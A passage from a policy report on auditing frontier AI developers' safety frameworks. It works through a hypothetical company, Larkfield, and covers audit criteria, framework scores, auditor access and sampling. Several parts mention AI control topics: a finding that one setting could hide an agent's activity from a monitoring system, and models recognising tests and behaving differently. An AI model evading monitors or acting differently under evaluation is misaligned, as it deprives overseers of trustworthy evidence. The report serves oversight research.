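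The adequacy auditor can fail Larkfield fairly only by using criteria the company could have known beforehand. Stelling and colleagues describe a chain of criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The examples and figures in the right-hand column are invented for Larkfield.

| Criterion | What it fixes | Larkfield's version might be |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | The most risk the company will accept, as a likelihood and a severity | Less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of contributing to a biological attack that kills more than 50 people |
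| Capability threshold | A measurable sign that the model has become dangerous | With the model's help, novices complete half the steps of a harmless practice procedure that they cannot complete without it |
| Safeguard threshold | A measurable sign that the protections work | Twenty expert testers with 100 hours each cannot get a full answer to any question on a secret list |
| Justification | Why meeting the safeguard threshold keeps the risk within the tolerance, with a margin for error | A model of how an attack would unfold and where the safeguards would interrupt it |
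| Fallback | What happens if the safeguards fall short | No release until they pass |

Together, the second and third rows require that if the model crosses the capability threshold, its protections must reach the safeguard threshold. If Larkfield had put the third row into its framework, the compliance auditor would have caught the failure too, because the testers succeeded within two days, which is less than 100 hours. The more precise a company's promises are, the more a compliance audit can find. The adequacy auditor would then concentrate on whether the thresholds are set at the right level. For example, 100 hours may be too short a test if a real attacker would have months.

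The first row is the hardest to apply, because nobody can measure a one-in-a-million chance of an attack that has never happened. Stelling and colleagues also accept a tolerance stated in words, such as a scenario the company commits not to make possible. An auditor can at least compare that scenario with what the testers managed to do.

### Where the criteria could come from

Legislators have the clearest right to decide how much danger the public should bear. The state laws already set part of a risk tolerance, because they define catastrophic risk by minimum figures for casualties and property damage, but they do not state how unlikely such an incident must be for the risk to be acceptable. A legislature could add a limit on probability, but it could hardly write the safeguard threshold, because the tests change too quickly for a statute.

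*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) proposes that regulators define common risk levels by listing things a model can do, because companies rely on phrases that each can interpret differently. Meta, for example, separated its levels by whether a model gives "significant uplift" to an attacker or would "uniquely enable" an attack. The same model might cross one company's threshold and fall below another's. Under the proposal, a model belongs at a level if it can perform any task listed for that level, or an unlisted task of equal difficulty or consequence. The company would then have to take the action that the regulator has attached to that level.

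Ayobami uses the stress testing of American banks as a precedent. Before the 2008 crisis, banks tested themselves against economic scenarios they had designed. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve supplied three standard scenarios, but banks could still use their own models to estimate the effects. An AI regulator could similarly describe the attacker and leave each developer to show how its safeguards would respond. The comparison is imperfect because every bank reports the result as a loss of capital, while AI developers have no common unit for the remaining risk.

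Other industries usually get their technical criteria from standards organizations. According to the committee's analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce preferred these organizations to the seven-member commission in SB 813, arguing that they bring together thousands of experts in specialized committees "over many years." The time this takes is a drawback here. Existing standards are probably most useful for the parts of a framework that are not specific to AI. Anthropic, for example, holds a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, as Homewood and colleagues note. An auditor can use such a standard when checking how a company protects its model weights, although it was not written with the theft of a frontier model in mind.

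Auditors could also look at what other developers do. When one company publishes detailed thresholds or hires outside testers, its rivals can no longer easily call the practice impossible. But if developers are measured only against each other, they can all become less careful together while each still looks normal. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's third framework, unlike its second, lets the company justify a release by how little risk it adds relative to competitors' models. Ayobami points to a similar clause in a 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, under which the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival had reached the same danger level without them.

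A safety case takes a different approach, by having the company propose and defend the criteria for its own system. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for frontier models typically rest on one of three arguments:

- inability, that the model lacks the dangerous capability
- control, that the safeguards would prevent harm even if the model has the capability
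- alignment, that the model is unlikely to attempt harmful actions

Larkfield's own tests rule out an inability argument. An argument that the model would not try to cause harm would not help much, since the danger comes from the person using it. Larkfield would need a control argument that lists the ways around its safeguards and gives evidence that each one is blocked. The auditor would look for routes the list omits and for weak evidence, and would soon ask about harmless-looking questions and retrained copies of the model.

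A safety case puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows the system best, and allows different companies to protect their models in different ways. It also gives an auditor something specific to criticize without requiring a universal checklist. But it still depends on someone's definition of acceptable risk, and it can go out of date. Google DeepMind promised in its second framework to update its safety cases through adversarial testing and revised threat models, but under the third they "may be updated if deemed necessary."

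### Scoring the published frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organization SaferAI, scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas. Each criterion had a checklist, and scores ran from 0 percent, for a topic the company never mentioned, to 100 percent, for exemplary treatment. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers did the first scoring, two more reviewed every score for consistency, and the team published its reasoning for all 780 scores.

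Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 percent. Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best performer on every criterion would score 54 percent.

| Area | Median score | Score if a company matched the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards and security) | 21% | 54% |
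| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The companies scored lowest on the criteria an adequacy auditor would need most. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, usually because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without conditions an outsider could check. Nine of the twelve scored zero on commitments to look for previously unknown kinds of risk.

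The low totals reflect a deliberately demanding benchmark, drawn from industries with decades of practice, and weights that the researchers set themselves. Different criteria produce different rankings. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind here, 21 percent to 20, because its framework contained more explicit commitments, but AI Lab Watch, another rating project, looked at a wider range of evidence and gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Some frameworks have changed since the study. Anthropic's score is for a version from May 2025, which it replaced in February 2026.

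A larger limit is that the study judged documents, so a careless company with a well-written framework would score better than a careful one that writes little down. xAI, for instance, released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. The criteria also give more credit for making a commitment than for its quality, so a company can earn points for defining a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model in time. The researchers acknowledge that judging quality would take internal documents and evidence of how safeguards perform. With their method, they could find that Larkfield's phrase "appropriate safeguards" is too vague, but not that the filter fails in two days.

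### The objection that no agreed standard exists

Opponents of mandatory audits reasonably object that there are too few criteria to audit against. The committee's analysis of AB 1405, California's bill to register AI auditors, quotes a letter in which the Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent" and without comprehensive standards. Without such standards, adequacy audits may be premature, because the result will depend on which auditor a company hires. They may also let private firms make public policy by deciding how great a risk of mass death is tolerable.

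The scores suggest that agreement is closer on some topics than on others, which partly answers the objection that adequacy audits are premature. Banking, aviation and nuclear power have long used board risk committees, dedicated risk officers and internal audit. Stelling and colleagues therefore suspect that the gap in governance exists because companies have not adopted known practices, whereas better risk analysis may require new methods. Adequacy audits could begin with governance and security, where auditors can borrow from other fields, and add firm standards for capability and safeguard thresholds as the science improves.

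*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also proposes starting modestly, but it phases in the rigor of the audit. Its four AI Assurance Levels describe how deeply an auditor has checked and how much confidence the conclusion deserves. It recommends the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The rigor of the checking has to rise along with the criteria, because a strict standard is of little use if the auditor takes the company's word for everything.

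Delaying audits until a standard is finished might also mean it is never finished, because developing it depends partly on experience with audits. Anthropic argued in 2024 that nobody yet knew which standards were right for AI systems, and that "the way to learn that is to prototype such a regime."

In the meantime, auditors could give reasoned opinions instead of a simple pass or fail. The published reviews in Anthropic's 2026 proposal have this form. According to the committee's analysis, each would cover whether the developer's risk report gave enough information, whether the analysis was rigorous, whether the redactions were appropriate and whether the evaluator disagreed with the company's overall estimate of each risk. For Larkfield, a useful opinion would state the attacker the auditor had in mind, the tests, how long it took to defeat the filter and the danger that remained. A reader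 who thought the auditor had imagined too skilled an attacker could discount the conclusion and still learn from the tests.

Comparing companies would also help. If the same testers spent a week on each of six developers' models and defeated only Larkfield's safeguards, the results would show that Larkfield was behind, even without an absolute standard. This works only if auditors use common tests, and it cannot show that the best company is safe. Even the imaginary company with everyone's best practices scored only 54 percent.

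None of this fully answers the worry about auditors making policy. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own metrics and criteria rather than just confirm the tests a company chose. This is good protection against easy tests, but it gives a private firm considerable discretion. That discretion is easier to accept if the auditor estimates the remaining risk and a public body decides whether to tolerate it. It also matters less while the main consequence of a bad opinion is embarrassment. According to DLA Piper, the Great American AI Act would let auditors refer violations to federal and state attorneys general, and would require them to do so where catastrophic risk was imminent. If an audit can lead to legal action, companies have a strong claim to a public definition of "acceptable" before it begins.

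### Whether compliance audits reward vague promises

Limiting audits to compliance avoids most of these difficulties but may discourage companies from making precise commitments. Schwab argues that disclosure laws encourage companies to promise little, and annual audits strengthen that argument because they make a precise commitment more likely to produce a public finding of failure. A vague one, such as Larkfield's "appropriate safeguards," will pass almost indefinitely. Homewood and colleagues, who favor compliance reviews, warn that without more precise commitments the reviews could become "mere box-ticking exercises."

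Some safety frameworks have become vaguer over time. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions from two companies. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, xAI had dropped that commitment and replaced "would" with "may" throughout. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level for AI research partly as a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, and later changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates." No state required an audit at the time, so audits cannot have caused either change. The researchers caution that looser wording can reflect a lesson learned and does not prove that a company's practice got worse. The examples do show how easily a company can loosen a commitment, even when no audit is required.

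Explaining a change publicly doesn't solve the problem either. In 2026, Anthropic published extensive reasons for removing its commitment to unilaterally pause development. A compliance auditor would then apply the new version of the framework, whether or not those reasons were good.

One way a compliance audit can limit the damage is by checking against the statute as well as the framework. The Illinois section requires a framework to describe how the developer defines its capability thresholds and applies its safeguards, so an auditor could report that the words "appropriate safeguards" describe nothing and fall short of the law. The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit covers only the company's own framework, which would give an auditor less basis for that finding. The bill's adequacy assessments would fill the gap only for the very largest developers.

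Auditors could also be required to list every commitment that is too vague to test, as Homewood and colleagues suggest. The company could then rewrite these as conditional promises. For example, Anthropic had written that it "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions, and could instead specify the circumstances in which it would consult experts. The list could go in the Illinois report, among the auditor's recommendations for improving the company's compliance processes. Because the company must publish the report, Larkfield would find it harder to keep the same phrase year after year.

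Auditors must still choose how to read a vague promise. They could interpret "appropriate safeguards" as whatever Larkfield's head of safety sincerely considered appropriate, or as safeguards capable of preventing the harm the clause addresses. Under the second reading, a compliance audit would cover much of the question of adequacy. The engrossed Illinois bill does not specify which reading to use.

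## What auditors are allowed to see

Under either reading of "appropriate safeguards", the auditor needs evidence that only Larkfield has. To find out what the head of safety sincerely believed, an auditor would need the memo, the emails behind it and probably an interview. To find out whether the safeguards could prevent harm, the auditor would need to attack the model. A law that gives auditors access to the files but not the model therefore limits how much of the promise they can test.

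### Evidence for each claim

Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty kinds of information an auditor might use, from model weights to casual conversations with employees. The table groups the kinds most important for a safety framework by the claim they help to check.

| Claim | What the auditor needs | What the auditor cannot conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| The published documents are accurate | Unredacted framework and transparency reports, full risk assessments | Whether redactions hide a broken commitment, or summaries leave out bad results |
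| A model is below a danger threshold | Test questions, scoring rules, logs of the model's answers, a version of the model without safeguards | Whether the company ran the tests as described, and whether a low score shows inability or only refusal |
| The right people approved a release | Decision logs, minutes, approval emails | Whether approval came before the release, and whether anyone overruled an objection |
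| Staff follow the written procedures | Interviews with staff in several departments | Whether daily practice matches the documents |
| Model weights are secure | Access records, security designs, results of past break-in tests | Whether a thief could copy the model and run it without safeguards |
| Safeguards protect the public | The deployed models, in each configuration that customers use | Whether the tested version is the one in use |
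| The company controls the risks of internal use | Unreleased models, the permissions they have, records of computing use | Whether the most dangerous model is one the auditor never saw |

To test for dangerous capabilities, auditors need a version of the model that customers don't normally see. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will score badly on a test of dangerous knowledge even if it has that knowledge. Auditors can find out whether it does by testing a "helpful-only" version, which has minimal safeguards.

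Access to one product is rarely enough. An auditor given only Larkfield's consumer product would have missed that the company's filter did not cover business customers. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion about a whole company based on a part of it. A company can also loosen a filter or connect a model to a new tool without changing the model, so the auditor has to confirm that the tested setup matches the one in use.

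Models used only inside the company are the hardest to check, because an auditor may not know they exist. One of the two OpenAI models behind the July 2026 breach was unreleased. Records of computing use can help auditors find such models. If Larkfield's data centers logged 10 million chip-hours in a quarter, and the projects it disclosed account for 7 million, the auditor would know to ask about the other 3 million.

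Written records can be complete and still mislead. Larkfield's signed memo shows that the head of safety approved the safeguards, but an interview might reveal that the safety team had only an afternoon to review them. Interviews also help the auditor judge how much to trust the other evidence by showing who wrote each document and what pressure that person was under.

### How far into the model an auditor needs to go

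With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including the weights and the activations, which are the numbers each layer passes to the next. Gray-box access lies in between and might include the probability the model gave to each possible next word.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what deeper access adds. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how many of a target model's layers these could read, how many queries they could make and how large they were, as a stand-in for computing power. The value of access depended on the task:

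- To estimate whether a simple classifier treated two groups differently, the simulated auditors gained more from extra queries and computing power than from seeing inside.
- To detect whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different question, they depended on internal access, above all to the model's early layers.
- To detect lies by four large language models, they needed one layer of internal access, and going deeper mattered much less.

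An auditor who can't see a model's internals might therefore negotiate for more queries and computing power instead. This works badly when the auditor suspects the company of tampering with the answers, which is when skeptics would most want an audit. The exact amounts needed to make up for the missing access probably won't carry over to safety frameworks, because none of the three tasks concerned catastrophic risk and two of them used very small models. Queries also can't show who approved a release, however many the auditor runs.

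### The four AI Assurance Levels

In the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose, each level adds to the access of the one below it.

| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Can miss | Feasible (estimate from January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already |
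| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems; decision records, test logs and computing records; interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; broken procedures in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere in the company; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools | Possibly early 2027 |
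| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3, because up to AAL-2 the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them. An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could also report having reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. An auditor would need AAL-3 to report that the company had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. AAL-4 is meant for cases where AAL-3 is not enough, such as checking compliance with an AI agreement between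 the United States and China.

The dates for the top two levels are rough and assume that significant investment would begin soon. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. AAL-2 mainly needed better ways to protect companies' intellectual property and more standardized methods. Even if the estimate for AAL-2 was a year too optimistic, audits at that level should be possible when the Illinois duty begins in January 2028.

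Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. A large frontier developer could easily afford an AAL-2 audit, so cost is a weak reason to stop at AAL-1.

### The access clauses

The Illinois law does not name an assurance level, so much depends on its access clause, which gives the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. The table compares that clause with the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, and with the two kinds of audit in the later FRONTIER Act.

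| | Illinois | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor can see | Necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents | Necessary materials, records, personnel and systems | Same as the Great American AI Act | Same as the Great American AI Act |
| Limits the developer may impose | Security protocols, including limits on taking notes, copying, keeping or removing materials; on-site review; confidentiality | Security protocols, access limitations and confidentiality, if reasonable and narrowly tailored | Same as Illinois | Security protocols and confidentiality, if reasonable and narrowly tailored |
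| Must the report disclose the limits? | Not expressly | Yes, if material | Not expressly | Yes, if material |
| Penalty for refusing access | None specifically | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day |

Illinois gives auditors access to "materials," while the federal texts add "personnel" and "systems." An Illinois developer could argue that the auditor has a right to documents but not to interviews or to the model. The auditor would have a good case for interviews, because the law requires an assessment of internal controls, which is hard to do without talking to senior staff. The case for access to the model is weaker in a compliance audit, unless the developer's framework includes a commitment to a result that only a test can confirm. On its narrowest reading, the Illinois clause would give an auditor much of the paperwork of AAL-2 without the technical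 access of AAL-1.

Auditors may also lack access to the incident reports developers file with the state. The duty to report critical safety incidents falls outside the audited section of the law, so a developer might withhold its incident files as unnecessary for the audit. But its framework must describe how it identifies and responds to such incidents, and an auditor could hardly check whether it follows that process without seeing some of the files.

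The federal texts also require "timely" access, a word missing from the Illinois clause. Without a timing requirement, a company could provide all the access it promised but deliver the important files in the last week of a short audit. The FRONTIER Act would give adequacy assessors access "upon request," which is slightly weaker than the access "at any time" described in the summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

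Illinois has no specific penalty for obstructing an auditor. It does penalize a developer that fails to have an audit performed as the law requires, and the Attorney General could argue that an audit without the necessary access does not count. That case would be harder to win than one under the federal texts, which would penalize the refusal to give access itself.

The Great American AI Act is weaker than the Illinois measure in one respect, because it would let developers impose "access limitations," which could mean withholding some information altogether. The restrictions listed in the Illinois measure only control how the auditor handles information. The FRONTIER Act omits "access limitations" from its clause on adequacy assessments.

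### When restrictions weaken an audit

A restriction does little harm if it controls where information goes but still lets the auditor examine it properly. Suppose Larkfield has a list of 200 questions it uses to test knowledge of pathogens. An auditor can read the list in a locked room and write down whether the questions are hard enough without copying any of them. The auditor can examine the layout of the network that stores the model weights in the same way. These details would be dangerous if they leaked, and the auditor doesn't need to take them away to report a finding.

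A ban on notes is much more damaging when the auditor has to compare many records. To check that Larkfield finished its tests before each release, an auditor might need to match hundreds of log entries against approval emails and server records, and nobody can do this reliably from memory. Notes are also the auditor's evidence if the company disputes a finding. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record their procedures, evidence and reasoning well enough for another auditor or an oversight body to verify the results, but a strict ban on notes would make that kind of record impossible.

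The Illinois legislature seems to have expected auditors to take notes, because the law exempts their "work papers" and "notes" from public records requests if the state receives them. Yet the law lets the developer forbid the auditor to keep materials and does not require the restriction to be reasonable. Under the Great American AI Act, both the developer and the auditor would have to keep the evidence supporting the report for at least five years. A workable arrangement in Illinois would be for the auditor to keep full working papers on a secure computer at the developer's offices, under the auditor's control.

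On-site review is easier to defend, provided the auditor has enough time and can bring in specialists. A short visit or a narrow list of questions makes it a problem. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers in the only outside investigation of OpenAI's July breach worked at the company's offices for six days and could not query the main model involved.

An auditor can partly make up for any restriction by disclosing it. A reader who knows that the auditor saw no internal models will not take a clean report as evidence about them. The Illinois law requires the audit report to describe "the nature of the information reviewed." An auditor could use that description to list what the company withheld, but the law does not require such a list.

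### Trade secrets, model weights and national security

Companies have good reasons to worry about wide access. Every extra person who can reach the model weights is another target for spies and criminals. Auditors who work for several developers could carry ideas from one to another, perhaps without meaning to. Detailed results from tests on biological weapons could help an attacker. Export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing some information, and privacy law restricts access to some datasets. Goyal and colleagues note that even black-box access carries risks, because people can use it to extract training data or train a rival model on the outputs.

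Much of this danger comes from information leaving the company, which an audit seldom requires. The auditor can run tests on the developer's servers while the weights stay there. Companies negotiating a merger have a similar problem, since they must examine each other's sensitive data while still competitors. They use "clean rooms," isolated environments for analyzing the data, and "clean teams," people who see the data but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest.

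If auditors work in a room that belongs to Larkfield, the company could watch their screens, learn the test questions and train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure environments that also prevent the company from observing or influencing the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried using software called PySyft with specialized hardware to protect both sides' information during an evaluation. As of January 2026, they had tried this only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

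Dividing the work among vetted staff limits the damage from any one leak. A security specialist could study how Larkfield stores its weights while a biologist reads the pathogen results, and neither would see the other's material. Too much division brings back the abstraction errors that wide access is supposed to prevent, so the lead auditor still has to see enough to combine the findings. Strict vetting also reduces the number of people who can do the work. Goyal and colleagues describe a range of options between having a few evaluators work inside companies with extensive access and having many outside auditors with more independence but less access.

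Companies can also use secrecy as an excuse to withhold access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors draw an adverse inference, meaning they count the refusal against the company. They also recommend a fair process for settling disputes. This puts pressure on companies that are hiding bad results. A company with a real security concern can still offer the auditor another way to check the same claim.

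Auditors who see secrets should owe the company a duty of confidentiality, with penalties for breaking it. But if the duty has no exceptions, an auditor who discovers an urgent danger may be unable to warn anyone outside the company. The Great American AI Act would require licensed auditors to refer a violation to attorneys general within seven days if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would give an assessor who found such a risk 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, but it would give compliance auditors no equivalent route.

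Illinois provides no such route either. Developers may impose confidentiality requirements on auditors, and the law makes no explicit exception for emergencies. Like California's, its whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for critical safety risks, which probably excludes an outside auditor's staff. The state could add a confidentiality exception for auditors' reports to the Attorney General without exposing trade secrets to the public, as long as it extended its public records exemption for audit papers to those reports.

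## How an audit is carried out and how often

Even with complete access, an auditor could not read everything Larkfield produces in a year. Suppose its framework governs 40 decisions a year about whether to release a model, start using one in-house or give one access to a new tool. Every decision leaves test logs, emails and server records, and the auditor may have only a few weeks. The auditor has to choose which records to examine and work out how far the findings apply to the rest.

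### Setting the scope

The auditor and the company first agree on which period, models and decisions the audit will cover, and when it will end. A fixed end date keeps the cost predictable, but they have to choose it before the auditor knows how complicated the company's systems are. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a flexible alternative. The audit continues, up to a maximum length, until the auditor either has finished an agreed list of tests or can answer each question with an agreed level of confidence. The engrossed Illinois bill would permit either arrangement.

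The auditor also needs a complete list of decisions. If Larkfield leaves off its decision to connect an in-house model to the internet, no sample drawn from the list will include it. To check for omissions, the auditor can compare the list with release dates, changes to models' permissions and records of computing use.

### Turning promises into checkable statements

The simplest method that Homewood and colleagues consider is to grade the company on each promise as written, for example as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. This is cheap, and readers can match the grades to the published framework. But two auditors could easily grade a promise of "appropriate safeguards" differently.

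A company can instead translate its framework into controls, which are policies, procedures or technical measures that change a risk. In one example from Homewood and colleagues, the objective is to keep a safety case accurate after a model's release. The controls include assigning two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing the threats every three months and holding a meeting after each release. An auditor can answer yes or no for each control. Finance and technology companies already use this kind of audit.

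A third method grades how mature each process is, from improvised to continuously improved. Homewood and colleagues think this probably goes beyond a compliance review, which needs only one passing level.

In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, also proposes that evaluators start from a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. Trying to falsify the claims is important because an auditor who looks only for supporting records will usually find some.

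Larkfield's promise to apply "appropriate safeguards" might become these four statements:

| Statement | Evidence that the control exists | Evidence that it operates |
|---|---|---|
| Staff test every model before release or in-house use | A procedure that names the tests and who runs them | Dated logs for each decision the auditor examines |
| The head of safety can stop a release | A written rule giving that person the power | Approvals dated before release, and at least one record of a refusal or delay |
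| The filter covers every customer | A design document that includes business customers | Test requests that the auditor sends through a business account |
| Staff retest the safeguards every three months | A schedule and a responsible person | Four sets of results, with a record of how staff fixed any failures |

The findings in the last two columns can differ. Larkfield could have a well-written procedure that its staff ignore when a release is late. In a three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, a researcher from the evaluation organization METR found that changing one setting could keep an AI agent's activity out of a working monitoring system. A reviewer who only confirmed that the system existed would have missed this.

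Homewood and colleagues expect the company, or a firm it hires, to identify or design the controls before the review. This is efficient but lets the company choose controls that are easy to meet. For example, Larkfield might write the control as "a filter is running" without saying whom the filter covers. The auditor should therefore check that the controls, taken together, would fulfill the promise. Preferably, the auditor should raise any objections before the audited year begins, so that Larkfield knows the rules by then.

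### From a minimal to a comprehensive review

Homewood and colleagues set out three levels of ambition for each part of a voluntary review. Companies can mix them.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the four largest accounting firms | The same, plus an AI evaluation firm | The same, plus experts in several fields |
| Evidence | Organization charts, board minutes and public documents | Also internal procedures, approval emails and staff interviews | Also daily operations, system logs and technical tests |
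| Assessment | Grades for the promises as written | A light set of controls | A detailed set of controls |
| Disclosure | An announcement that the review took place | The overall result in public, a summary for key stakeholders | A public summary, details for key stakeholders |
| Response to noncompliance | No delay to the company's plans | Delay certain actions until a few key areas comply | Delay certain actions until a broader set of key areas complies |
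| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Under the minimalist version, an accounting firm would see that Larkfield has a head of safety and a board that discusses risk, and would probably grade the company as compliant. Under the more ambitious version, an engineer might mention in an interview that the filter doesn't cover business customers. Under the comprehensive version, a tester would send requests through a business account, so the auditors wouldn't depend on anyone mentioning the gap.

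The choices in designing an audit depend on each other. Homewood and colleagues note that an evaluation firm adds little if the review is limited to organization charts and minutes, and that assessing a set of controls usually requires more detailed evidence. Illinois requires a yearly audit with a published report and an assessment of internal controls, so its audit can hardly be minimalist. But the law does not specify how many controls to test or how thoroughly.

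The row on noncompliance covers how the company responds to it. Larkfield could commit in advance to withholding new tools from its in-house models if an audit finds that staff skipped the required tests. This would give managers a strong reason to keep testing, but it could also tempt them to make a quick, superficial fix to get the restriction lifted.

### How many decisions to check

Suppose 3 of Larkfield's 40 decisions broke its framework, and the auditor picks 10 at random. The first pick has a 37 in 40 chance of missing all three breaches. If it does, the second has a 36 in 39 chance, and so on down to 28 in 31 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives a 0.41 chance of missing every breach, so the auditor has a 59 percent chance of finding at least one.

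| Decisions examined | Chance of finding a breach if there are 3 | Chance if there is only 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 13% |
| 10 | 59% | 25% |
| 20 | 88% | 50% |
| 30 | 99% | 75% |

Finding no breaches in a sample of 10 decisions is weak evidence that Larkfield follows its framework. Even if 9 of the 40 decisions had broken it, a random sample of 10 would include none of them about one time in 20. For catastrophic risk, the most important breach may be the only one of its kind, so the right-hand column is more worrying.

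Auditors can often improve their chances of finding a breach by choosing decisions that look risky. At Larkfield, these might involve a model close to a danger threshold, a tight deadline, an objection from staff or new permissions for an in-house model. Suppose 12 of the 40 decisions fit this description and all three breaches are among them. Examining 6 of the 12 at random would find at least one breach 91 percent of the time, more often than examining 20 chosen at random from the full list.

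This works only if the auditor guesses correctly where the problems are. If all three breaches were among the 28 ordinary decisions, an auditor who looked only at risky ones would find nothing. A sensible compromise for 10 checks is to examine 6 risky decisions and 4 random ordinary ones. That keeps the 91 percent chance of finding at least one breach if the guess is right and leaves a 38 percent chance if it is wrong. The auditor also shouldn't tell Larkfield beforehand which features count as risky, or staff may take care only with those decisions.

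A purely random sample also lets the auditor estimate the total number of breaches. If one of 10 sampled decisions is a breach, the best estimate is about 4 in the full 40, and the auditor has good reason to check more. The breach rate among hand-picked decisions is a poor guide to the rest.

### Reviewing and repeating evaluations

Some of the records are test results, and an auditor has to decide whether to trust them, because good tests are hard to build. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on tests someone built.

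Reviewing a test costs much less than repeating it. The auditor can read the questions, rescore a sample of the answers and check whether the company made a serious attempt to draw out the model's abilities. Repeating a test makes most sense when a decision depended on the result and the result could easily have gone the other way. If a company's danger threshold is 50 percent and a model scored 48, the auditor should run the test again. If the model scored 5, reviewing the logs may be enough, unless they suggest the model was refusing to answer.

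The Massachusetts Senate has passed a provision requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable AI models for catastrophic risk. The House version of the bill does not include this requirement, and negotiators from the two chambers have until January 5, 2027 to agree, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*.

A model may also recognize a test and behave differently. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this among the reasons why outsiders should not test only the finished model shortly before release. An auditor who sees a model behave well can therefore conclude only that it did so under the test conditions, though dangerous behavior is still an important finding.

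Records of a model's ordinary work inside the company can help, since the model has less reason to treat that work as a test, but they cover only situations that have already arisen. If an auditor finds that the model behaves clearly differently in tests than in ordinary work, the auditor should place less weight on all of the model's good results and more on safeguards that don't depend on its good behavior, such as limits on which systems it can access.

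This problem affects compliance findings less than adequacy findings. Whether Larkfield ran its tests on time and whether the right person approved the release are facts about people and records, and they don't depend on how the model behaved.

### From findings to an opinion

Suppose a thorough auditor finds all three of Larkfield's breaches. In February, the head of safety approved a minor update one day after its release. In June, a team connected an in-house model to the internet without running the required tests. In October, Larkfield relied on test results a month older than its framework allows when it opened a model to a new group of customers.

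Under the Illinois bill, the auditor would have to decide which of these are material deviations. The June breach seems material by itself, because the tests could have changed the decision and the model could have done serious harm. The February approval looks minor if it was a single slip. If the auditor found that approvals regularly came after releases, the same lapse would be material too, because it would mean that nobody could stop a release. So the auditor needs to know the cause of each breach, how often it happened and whether anyone tried to hide it, as well as its size.

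Larkfield should then see the draft findings, because it may be able to show that the June tests took place under another project's name or that the auditor misread a date. Charnock and colleagues suggest a limited time for correcting factual errors, with the evaluator keeping editorial control. Without a time limit, a company could delay an unwelcome finding by disputing it.

Finally, the auditor reaches an opinion on whether Larkfield "substantially complied." A mistaken opinion either falsely reassures the public about a company that broke its framework or brings unfair publicity to one that followed it.

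### Yearly, twice yearly or after an event

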